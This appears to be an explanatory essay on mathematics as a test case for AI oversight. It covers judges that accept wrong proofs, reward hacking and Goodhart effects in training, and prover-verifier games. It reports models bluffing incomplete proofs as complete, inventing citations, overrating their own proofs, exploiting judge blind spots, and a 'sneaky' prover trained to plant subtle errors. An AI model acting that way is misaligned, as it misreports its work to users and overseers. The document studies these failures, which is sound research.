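# Convincing proofs and correct proofs: mathematics as a test case for AI oversight

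## Informal proofs, fallible judges and the oversight problem

Developers often train large language models to write mathematical proofs by rewarding the proofs that a judge accepts. The judge can be a mathematician, but in training it is usually another language model, because training requires far more verdicts than mathematicians could supply. Both kinds of judge make mistakes, so a wrong proof can earn the reward if it looks right. Somebody can usually find out later whether the judge was right about a proof. AI safety researchers care about these mistakes because developers supervise AI in much the same way on tasks where nobody can easily find out.

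### Proofs for readers and proofs for computers

A proof is an argument showing that a statement must be true, given things already known or assumed. David Hilbert made the idea exact about a hundred years ago. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates his definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which either is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, some statement A and "A implies the new statement". Checking such a list takes patience but no insight, so a computer can do it. Today a formal proof is written in a programming language such as Lean, and the computer checks every step.

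Mathematicians hardly ever write proofs in Hilbert's strict form, and Nesterov knows of nobody who has submitted an article with such proofs. They write informal proofs, which are arguments in ordinary prose and symbols that leave the routine steps for the reader to fill in. Acceptance, the judge's verdict that a proof is correct, therefore depends on both the proof and how well the judge reads it.

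The main reason not to ask for formal proofs every time is that they are much harder to produce. MathArena, a testing platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, includes 41 statements from recent research papers that a model has to prove in Lean. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model tested in the spring of 2026 proved 17% of them, and notes that a single proof may take thousands of lines of code. Translating a finished prose proof into Lean by machine is also unreliable, according to *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025).

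An easier way to avoid relying on a judge is to compare only the final answer with an answer key. Ma and colleagues give two reasons why this fails for proofs. Many problems have the form "prove that..." and so have no final answer to compare. When there is a final answer, a solution can contain serious errors and still reach it.

### A five-line false proof

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Here is an argument that multiplying the first n primes together and adding 1 always gives a prime.

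1. Let N be the product of the first n primes, plus 1.
2. Dividing N by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides N.
3. Any whole number above 1 that is not prime has a prime divisor smaller than itself.
4. By line 2, N has no such divisor.
5. So N is prime.

A hurried reader will probably try a few cases and find that the first five values of N (3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311) are all prime. Lines 2 and 3 are true and the conclusion seems to follow from them, so the reader accepts the argument.

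A careful reader will notice that line 4 doesn't follow from line 2. Line 2 rules out only the first n primes as divisors of N. Line 4 requires ruling out every prime smaller than N, and there are usually many primes between the nth prime and N. In the sixth case, N is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which equals 59 × 509, and both factors are larger than 13, the last prime on the list.

If an examiner had asked only whether 2,311 is prime, someone relying on this argument would have said yes and received full marks. The broken step can also lead to a true theorem. Euclid used the same product to show that there are infinitely many primes, and people often remember his proof as saying that N is itself a new prime. The web page *Euclid's Proof of the Infinitude of Primes (c. 300 BC)* calls this "a common mistake". The valid argument needs only that some prime divides N, since that prime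 cannot be on the list. Because the theorem is true, checking it would not reveal that the remembered argument is invalid.

### Training on a judge's verdict

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives a problem to the policy, which is the model being trained, and the policy writes several attempts. A judge reads each attempt and gives a verdict, which the developer converts into a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely and the others less likely. The process repeats with the next batch of problems.

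Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a loop of this kind at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their judge, a smaller language model, votes eight times on whether a solution's final answer is right. The reward is the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight earns 0.75. Judging whole proofs works the same way, and the scale can be large. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a proof writer at Nvidia on batches of 128 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 2,048 attempts for every adjustment of the model.

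This arrangement is usually called RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The training loop never uses ground truth, meaning the correctness of an output as established independently of the judge. The main alternative, RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), replaces the judge with an automatic check, such as a match with a known answer. This removes the judge's errors but brings back the problem with final answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that under such a reward, guessing and then checking the guess always beats giving up, and the reward does not distinguish an answer the model derived from one it found by searching.

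Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is given, without doing the task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable once people or programs optimize hard for it. This can happen without any scheming. If a proof attempt in which smooth wording covers a gap happens to get a good verdict, training makes such attempts more common.

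The problem gets worse when the judge is less capable than the policy. Methods for letting weaker judges supervise more capable systems are called scalable oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two common approaches: giving the weaker judge more computing power and having several strong systems debate in front of it. It warns that these may not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

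### Where the word "bluff" comes from

A bluff is a wrong or incomplete proof presented as complete. The word comes from *Proof or Bluff?* by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025). In March 2025, they gave language models that year's six USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) problems within hours of their release. They later extended the test to eleven models, with four attempts per problem. Two experts with olympiad backgrounds marked each solution out of seven.

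The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. Yet the models almost always presented their solutions as correct. The exceptions that Petrov and colleagues mention are two attempts at one problem by OpenAI's o3, which stated that it could not produce a rigorous solution. Human contestants who fail usually know that they have failed. Some of the models' habits seemed to come from training on final answers. They put answers in a box when the problem asked for none, and they asserted general patterns after checking only a few small cases. In all four of its attempts at the last problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the graders could not find.

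Petrov and colleagues did not train any models themselves, so their results don't show how much of the bluffing came from training and how much was there before. "Bluff" describes the output without implying intent.

A year later, models could solve such problems. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO in tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, and *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 solving all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) under strict marking. Bluffing declined more slowly than ability improved. Dekoninck and colleagues also took 87 statements from recent research papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it said that the statement was false or that it had no proof. GPT-5.4, which scored 95% on the USAMO, passed only 38% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, but still offered a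 proof of a false statement in more than a quarter of cases.

### The thesis

The argument that proof writing is a small version of the oversight problem runs like this.

1. Training rewards a proof when the judge accepts it.
2. Judges err, and they accept some wrong proofs.
3. Training makes whatever earns reward more common, so it finds the judge's errors and the proofs that exploit them.
4. Therefore outputs become more convincing than they are correct: with enough training, acceptance keeps rising while the share of correct proofs lags behind or falls.

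Training by design rewards proofs that a judge accepts, and there is plenty of evidence that judges err. In the 2025 olympiad test, Petrov and colleagues also tried language models as graders, giving them a marking scheme and a correct solution. Experts gave o3-mini's proofs 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5. Ma and colleagues compared six models' grades with those of experts on a scale of 0 to 7. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, all six models were too generous, by between 0.9 and 2.6 points on average. With both, o3's average bias almost disappeared. This matters for training because a judge of new problems may have no reference solution.

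Judges have improved since. When Dekoninck and colleagues graded the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4's marks were very close to the ones human reviewers settled on, though Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 59% where the humans gave 47%. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions and tested 20 models as graders. No model agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. Two experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time.

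Taking more votes helps up to a point. Moshkov and colleagues built a system for the 2026 IMO that accepted a proof only if 16 out of 16 judgments gave it full marks. In a later audit of 300 proofs, this rule accepted about 1% of the wrong ones but also rejected 81% of the correct ones. Three models from other companies decided which proofs counted as correct, so any errors those models missed affect these rates. One proof that the rule accepted relied on a symmetry that does not hold, and an explicit counterexample refutes its result. Eight further judgments from a third version of the model also gave this proof full marks.

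So the judges' mistakes were partly systematic, and the claim that training finds them depends largely on this. The policy can learn little from random mistakes, because no style of wrong proof does reliably better than another, but if a judge misses the same kind of gap every time, proofs with that gap reliably earn reward. At the IMO itself, the system's own judges and the outside models both gave two proofs more than the one point each that the official graders awarded. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share.

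Even so, training a model to convince a fallible judge may not teach it to write convincing but incorrect proofs. Correct proofs also convince judges, and a model that can solve the problem may find it easier to earn the reward that way. The judge's blind spots may also be too rare for the model to find during training. The harm from a given error rate also depends on how many of the proofs are wrong to begin with. However, most published error rates were measured on proofs that did not come from a model trained to convince the judge being tested, so they probably understate the error rate under such training. Only experiments that train a model against a judge, and track both how often the judge accepts its proofs and how often they are correct, can settle the question.

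### Why proofs make a good test

Such experiments need a way to tell which outputs are correct without relying on the judge. It is hard to say what that would be for an essay or a piece of advice. A proof, however, either establishes its statement or has a gap, and there are several independent ways to find out: an answer key if the problem has one, a Lean check if somebody can write the formal version, a counterexample, or a slow reading by specialists. The experts' disagreements over marks do little to undermine this, since many are about how many points an incomplete argument deserves.

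Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason. They had an answer key for every problem, but during judge-based training they used it only to measure the performance of the policy and the judge. The policy therefore learned as it would on a task with no answer key, while the researchers could see at each stage how often the judge was wrong. How far such results carry over to tasks that have no key is a separate question.

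## What happens to wrong proofs when acceptance is rewarded

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the harm from a judge's mistakes depends on the number of wrong proofs it reads. It also separates two effects of training that the thesis treats as one. Training can make the kinds of proof the judge already accepts more common, or it can find new ways to get wrong proofs accepted.

### One judge, two problems

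Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones, so its false-positive rate is 5%. Anyone who reads only the accepted proofs will care more about precision, the share of those proofs that are correct.

Suppose 60% of the model's attempts at an easy problem are correct. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 540 of the 600 correct ones and 20 of the 400 wrong ones. Precision is 540 out of 560 accepted attempts, or 96%.

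On a hard problem, where only 20 of 1,000 attempts are correct, the judge accepts 18 of the correct proofs and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. Precision is therefore 27%, since only 18 of the 67 accepted proofs are correct. The judge's error rates are the same as before, but it now reads 49 wrong proofs for every correct one.

A success rate of 2% is plausible for research problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI to screen 700 conjectures marked as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. Human experts classed 13 of them (just under 2%) as addressed, and eight of those 13 already had solutions in the literature. The comparison is rough because this figure is a share of problems, not of attempts.

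A faster way to get the same result is to multiply the odds that a proof is correct by the ratio of the judge's acceptance rate for correct proofs to its rate for wrong ones, here 90/5 = 18. On the hard problem, odds of 1 to 49 become 18 to 49. Precision therefore depends on the starting odds and on this ratio, which varies a lot among real judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. One language model, checking answers to a standard set of competition problems, accepted 84% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones. In another test, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score solutions, accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. The table applies these rates, and the 16-out-of-16 rule from Nvidia's olympiad system, to the two invented problems.

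| Judge | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | Precision, easy problem | Precision, hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judge | 90% | 5% | 96% | 27% |
| Language model checking answers | 84% | 34% | 79% | 5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 61% | 2% | 98% | 38% |
| 16-out-of-16 rule | 19% | about 1% | 97% | about 28% |

These rates come from different tests, so the precision figures are only illustrative. But on the hard problem, the strict voting rule is barely more precise than the invented judge, even though it rejects four out of five correct proofs. It accepts fewer correct proofs and fewer wrong ones, so the ratio between them stays about the same.

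### What selection does by itself

So far nobody has trained anything. In training, developers often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the policy doesn't lose its other abilities while chasing reward. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy is than the starting model to write that output. The policy then maximizes

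average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the weight of the penalty.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Imagine moving a sliver of probability from one output to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so any extra reward from the move must exactly equal the extra penalty. That condition holds only if reward minus β × log(new probability / starting probability) is the same for every output. Solving for the new probability gives

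new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

With a yes-or-no judge, an accepted proof has reward 1 and a rejected one has reward 0. Training therefore multiplies the probability of every accepted proof, correct or not, by exp(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Many developers use GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives a similar formula for GRPO with a drift penalty, in which all accepted outputs for a problem also share one factor.

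As β shrinks, the policy approaches the starting model with every rejected output removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this the filtered model. Sampling from the starting model until the judge accepts an output gives the same distribution without any training.

Here is the hard problem at several penalty weights:

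| β | Factor for accepted proofs | Correct proofs | Wrong proofs the judge accepts | Wrong proofs the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 9% | 25% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 21% | 58% | 20% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 27% | 73% | under 0.1% |

Training raises the share of attempts that are correct from 2% to 27%. It doesn't favor wrong proofs over correct ones, since every row has 49 accepted wrong proofs for every 18 accepted correct ones. But before training, 93% of the attempts were failures that the judge could recognize. After training, nearly all of those failures are gone, and most have been replaced by wrong proofs that the judge accepts.

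For a user who was already discarding rejected proofs, training doesn't change reliability on the hard problem, because 27% of accepted proofs are correct both before and after. But the user does lose a warning sign. Before training, the model failed to produce an acceptable proof 93% of the time, which clearly showed that the problem was too hard for it. After training, the acceptance rate is nearly 100% both on this problem and on the easy one, where 96% of the proofs are correct, so a developer watching only the acceptance rate could not tell the two problems apart.

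### Whether the judge repeats its mistakes

All this assumes that the judge always accepts the same wrong proofs. If it instead has a 5% chance of accepting any wrong proof each time it reads one, every wrong proof gets an average reward of 0.05, while every correct proof gets 0.9. At β = 0.1, the formula then multiplies the odds of each correct proof relative to each wrong one by exp(8.5), or about 4,900, and the share of correct proofs on the hard problem rises to 99%.

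Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, proved a general version of this for an idealized model of GRPO without the drift penalty. If the judge accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones, and its errors are random in this way, the wrong outputs eventually die out, and noise only slows the training. If the judge accepts wrong outputs more often, they take over. They then flipped rewards at random while training a small model to write Python programs, and saw the outcome switch at the predicted point.

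Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that random errors did little harm. They inverted the verdicts in a random 20% of batches, each made up of attempts at one programming problem. The final score stayed within about one point of training without the inversions, though their confidence intervals allow a larger loss. Results were mixed when the errors were a model judge's own mistakes. A model trained on the verdicts of a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a peak score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 from training on real tests, but a 4-billion-parameter judge's verdicts produced only 0.704. Each judge was used in only one run, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates.

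The evidence suggests that judges repeat their errors on proofs, as with the wrong proof that kept getting full marks in Nvidia's system. Real judges probably fall somewhere between the two extremes, accepting some wrong proofs every time, some half the time and most never. If the reward is an average over many votes, a wrong proof that convinces the judge every time gets a reward of 1, and a correct proof that convinces it nine times out of ten gets 0.9. By the formula, training at β = 0.1 then favours the wrong proof by a factor of 2.7. Training rewards proofs for being reliably convincing, and a correct proof with a hard step may be less reliably convincing than a wrong proof that reads smoothly.

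### When training finds new errors

The exact formula only reweights proofs that the starting model could already write, so under it the model discovers nothing new. Real training adjusts one set of parameters on thousands of problems, so a habit rewarded on one problem spreads to others. If the policy learns a style of wrong proof that the judge accepts 20% of the time instead of 5%, the ratio of acceptance rates drops from 18 to 4.5. Precision then falls from 96% to 87% on the easy problem, which a developer might not notice, and from 27% to 8% on the hard one.

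Concentration could have the same effect. Dymetman argues that when a real model cannot represent the filtered model exactly, a small β tends to drive it towards a few accepted outputs rather than the full range. The reward does not determine whether those outputs are correct. A stock phrase that hides a gap may well be easier to learn than a correct proof, because the phrase works on many problems and a correct proof usually works on only one.

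In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted repeatable errors in a checker to test their effect on training. The models were trained to add and subtract decimals. In one version the checker also accepted answers that were close, and the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, after which learning stalled. In other versions it accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", a model learned to open with it and then mostly did the sum properly, though accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and gave a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% for that model, against 85.6% with an accurate checker.

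The difference between those two words matters for proofs. Either word got the policy's answers accepted whether or not they were correct, but only one came with a habit that replaced the work of solving the problem. Egashira and colleagues also found that training could collapse completely even when the judge's initial false-positive rate was very low, so auditing the judge before training would not have predicted the collapse. Language-model judges have such triggers without anyone planting them. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to accept answers that opened that way.

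However, rewarding acceptance doesn't always teach a model to exploit gaps in the checker. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used ordinary programming tests that happened to miss some bugs. Close to half of the reward that leaked through the gaps went to programs with real bugs, but the share of these programs did not grow with training in any of the three families tested, and in one it shrank. This may be because each gap was specific to one task, so there was no general trick to learn. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that an error's frequency matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

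Selecting accepted proofs raises the share that are correct as long as the judge accepts correct proofs at a higher rate than wrong ones. Even on the hard problem, the share rises from 2% to 8%. It can fall from its peak when the false-positive rate climbs, but it can end below its starting point only if the judge comes to accept bluffs at a higher rate than correct proofs, or if the policy stops producing correct work, as with "python".

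### Paying for admissions

The calculation so far leaves out the policy's option of giving up. If admitting failure earns nothing, any attempt with some chance of acceptance is worth more. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved this for tests that give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

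Suppose that a developer pays 0.1 for an admission. With the original judge, an attempt that has chance c of being correct earns on average

0.9 × c + 0.05 × (1 − c) = 0.05 + 0.85c.

This is less than 0.1 when c is below 0.05/0.85, or about 6%. On the hard problem an attempt earns 0.067, so admitting failure pays. On the easy one it earns 0.56, so trying pays. In general, the threshold is

(admission reward − false-positive rate) / (share of correct proofs accepted − false-positive rate).

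With the 20% judge, the numerator is negative. Submitting an attempt with no chance of being correct earns 0.2, twice the reward for honesty, so admission is never the better choice.

The developer could raise the admission reward to 0.24, which brings the threshold back to about 6%. But if the false-positive rate is still 5%, the same reward moves the threshold to 22%, and the policy learns to give up on problems it would solve one time in five. To set the reward well, the developer has to know the false-positive rate on the policy's current outputs, which a developer without ground truth doesn't know.

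Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors instead. The test instructions would state a confidence level t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, so answering would raise the expected score only if the chance of being correct was above t. Setting t to 0.1 gives the same break-even point as an admission reward of 0.1. With a fallible judge, though, t is a threshold on the chance that a proof is accepted, not the chance that it is correct. If t is 0.9 and the judge rejects 10% of correct proofs, a proof that is certain to be correct only breaks even.

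*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The training checked answers automatically, which is a favourable case because such checks almost never accept a wrong answer, so even a small reward for admitting ignorance can be worth more than a hopeless guess.

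The threshold also assumes that the policy can't predict which of its bluffs will succeed. If the judge's errors repeat and the policy has learned a bluff that always works, that bluff earns 1, which is more than the 0.1 for an admission, however hard the problem is.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimised reward models

Goodhart's law goes back to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant that distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and each has a counterpart in proof writing:

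- **Regressional:** the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting on it also selects for luck. This is the hard problem under selection alone, with full acceptance and 27% correctness.
- **Extremal:** optimization pushes outputs into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. The rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 20% belongs here.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal go together without one producing the other. If good proofs tend to be long and tidy, training can make bad proofs long and tidy too.
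- **Adversarial:** whoever is being measured works to defeat the measure. That would require a policy that picks its errors because it expects the judge to miss them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on this subject in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimized a GPT-3-style policy to score well on these smaller models. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

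They modelled the gold score after reinforcement learning as d × (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. Larger imitation models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

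Gao and colleagues showed that regressional effects with well-behaved noise could not explain the fall, since they slow the gain in true quality without reversing it. They attributed most of it to extremal effects. The proof calculation follows the same pattern. Selection by a fixed judge raises the figure for the hard problem to 27%, and only a change in the false-positive rate brings it back down to 8%. Gao and colleagues also found that in their setting the KL penalty acted much like early stopping, since a heavier penalty left the policy at an earlier point on the same curve. In the table above, a larger β likewise leaves more visible failures but the same ratio of 49 to 18 among accepted proofs.

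The analogy has limits. Gao and colleagues used a score with no ceiling as the reward, so a bad answer could outscore every good one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the measure's errors have heavy enough tails, meaning that very large errors are not that rare, the highest-scoring items can be worse than those just below them. A single yes-or-no verdict caps the reward, so a bluff can at best tie with a correct proof. Gao and colleagues also did not expect to see the adversarial kind, because their models were too weak for it, but that was in 2022 and is little evidence about current models.

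### Which assumptions an experiment can check

The calculation uses the same error rates for easy and hard problems. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found no predictable link between a problem's difficulty and how often judges reject wrong answers to it, which supports using a 5% false-positive rate for both. But judges rejected correct answers more often on harder problems. One judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. At the 49% rate, precision on the invented hard problem would be 17% instead of 27%. *Variation in Verification* also found that stronger models' errors are harder to spot, so a false-positive rate measured on a weak policy's proofs may be too low for a strong one.

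The calculation also leaves out learning. Training on many problems might teach the policy some mathematics and raise its success rate on the hard problem from 2% to 10%. Precision would then be 67% with the original judge and 33% with the judge that has a 20% error rate, both higher than the 27% from selection alone. Whether training raises or lowers precision therefore depends partly on how much the policy's ability improves and how much the judge's error rate rises.

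Selection alone can raise the false-positive rate, so a rise is weaker evidence than it seems that the policy has learned new ways to fool the judge. In the last row of the table for the hard problem, the judge accepts more than 99% of the wrong proofs that the policy still writes, although the judge hasn't changed and the policy has found nothing new. Selection has removed the wrong proofs that the judge would have caught. On problems the policy trained on, researchers can therefore use the filtered model as a baseline, by running the judge over the starting model's attempts and counting how many of the accepted proofs are correct. If a smaller share of the trained policy's proofs are correct, training has done more than select among proofs the starting model already wrote. Problems the policy has never seen give a cleaner test, because a higher false-positive rate there must come from something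 general that the policy has learned about writing proofs. Giving the judge the same wrong proofs several times would show how consistently it repeats its errors, and so whether to expect a false-positive rate nearer 27% or 99%.

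## Provers trained to help or to mislead a reader

OpenAI published an early controlled test of persuasion in mathematics in July 2024. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model in two roles. They rewarded it in one role for correct solutions that convinced a weaker model, and in the other for wrong solutions that convinced the weaker model. They then showed people solutions to problems with known answers. They called a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to notice any error.

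### A game between a prover and a verifier

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design. Its game has a prover, which is a capable but untrusted model, and a verifier, which is a weaker model that acts as the judge. The verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends it one message and earns reward when the verifier answers yes, regardless of the correct answer. The two are therefore rewarded for the same verdict when the true answer is yes, and for opposite verdicts when it is no.

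The aim is a verifier with two properties from complexity theory. Completeness means that some prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that no prover can convince it of a false one, so its false-positive rate is zero even against a prover trained to attack it.

Whether the game leads to a complete and sound rule depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can learn from any information in the prover's messages, so the prover does best by sending uninformative ones. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, it has to choose a rule that will hold up against the prover's best reply. Anil and colleagues proved that in this order, if a complete and sound rule exists, the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound ones.

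In one toy task, a verifier had to name the colour of a small plus sign in a grid of red and blue squares, but it could see only the part of the grid that the prover chose. After training, the verifier was frozen while the prover kept training to fool it. The verifier still rejected the false claims. Another verifier, trained only with a prover that argued for the right answer, accepted every false claim once a prover started making them.

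### The training loop

Kirchner and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with word problems from grade-school mathematics, and added 100,000 similar problems that ChatGPT generated. They split the problems in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same ones. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main runs the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the computing power spent on a model's initial training. Each round went as follows.

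1. The prover writes solutions to the verifier's half of the problems, and a program labels each one correct or wrong by comparing its final answer with the answer key.
2. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. For each pair, training raises 1/(1 + exp(wrong score − correct score)), which stands for the probability that the verifier prefers the correct one.
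3. A fresh copy of the prover trains on the other half of the problems, using the verifier's scores. A prompt tells it to be helpful or sneaky, and the sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
4. The new solutions, including wrong ones that fooled the verifier, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

To calculate the reward, they compared each solution's score with the average score for the same problem and role. In the table, v is the solution's score minus that average.

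| Role and result | Score above average | Score at or below average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, correct | +v | −1 |
| Helpful, wrong | −v | −1 |
| Sneaky, wrong | +v | −1 |
| Sneaky, correct | −v | −1 |

Suppose four attempts by the helpful prover score 3, 2, 0 and −1, which average 1. If the first is wrong and the second is correct, they earn −2 and +1. The other two earn −1 each even if they are correct, so the helpful prover loses points for a correct answer with an unconvincing explanation.

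A more natural-looking reward worked worse than the one in the table. It gave the prover the verifier's score if the solution was correct or incorrect as the role required, and −2 otherwise. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style without checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout training with this reward, but its accuracy was close to chance by the last round with the reward in the table.

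The sneaky prover's errors changed as the verifier improved. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. In round 1 the sneaky solution was correct until the last line, which gave 5 times 9 as 36. By round 3 all the arithmetic was correct, but the solution used 3 times 5 instead of 3 times 3 for Shawna's age, which made her father 75.

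To test whether the verifiers had become harder to fool, Kirchner and colleagues trained new attackers against them with three different rewards. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. With a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4.

### Rewarding the verifier's score alone

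Unlike ordinary training, the sneaky prover's training rewarded wrong answers. But Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover that had neither the helpful nor the sneaky role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. This part of the study is closest to the thesis that rewarding acceptance favours bluffs.

In early rounds the prover learned to exploit the verifier, and its accuracy collapsed. The researchers stopped each run once accuracy fell below 20%. The starting model was already fairly good at these problems, so training on convincingness alone made it less accurate. Selection by a fixed yes-or-no judge that prefers correct solutions could not have lowered accuracy, but the verifier's score, like the reward in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, had no upper limit.

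Retraining the verifier on the prover's output helped. The collapse generally took longer to appear in later rounds, and with some of the larger verifiers it eventually stopped happening within 8,000 steps. But the retraining used the answer key to label the bluffs, so a developer without ground truth could not have done the same.

### How the human readers did

In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments. They had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw an even mix of correct and wrong solutions, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

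Some of these solutions came from a prover that was rewarded only for matching the answer key, and never for misleading anybody. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and late in training became largely unintelligible while still reaching the right answer. Contractors took longer over them and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors as on solutions from less heavily trained models. The contractors' accuracy dropped most on problems that the prover could not solve reliably, which is where a user most needs to be able to check the solution.

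With the helpful prover, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, and it solved far more problems. However, its accuracy rose only half as much as that of the prover trained on correctness alone, a shortfall researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained on correctness alone.

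The evidence about misleading solutions is much weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, but they tested this only in a pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, and in the appendix Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Learning is unlikely to explain the decline, since practice should have made the contractors better, but fatigue could.

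A separate check with GPT-4 does suggest that the errors became subtler. GPT-4 rated short portions of each sneaky solution. Over the rounds, the average rating rose while the lowest stayed very low, as one would expect if each solution had a single bad step and the rest were sound.

The main study also included wrong solutions, but these came from provers that had been rewarded for being right. Only the study's pilot tested how often people accept wrong solutions that training has made as convincing as possible. Average accuracy is also an imprecise measure here, because it can rise when readers accept more correct solutions or when they reject more wrong ones, and only the second lowers the false-positive rate.

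### When a small model and a person disagree

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions easier for a small model to check were also easier for people. One possible reason is that on simple word problems, a small model and a hurried person both need short steps with every calculation written out. This may not be true of harder mathematics, where a small model could depend on cues that mean nothing to a person.

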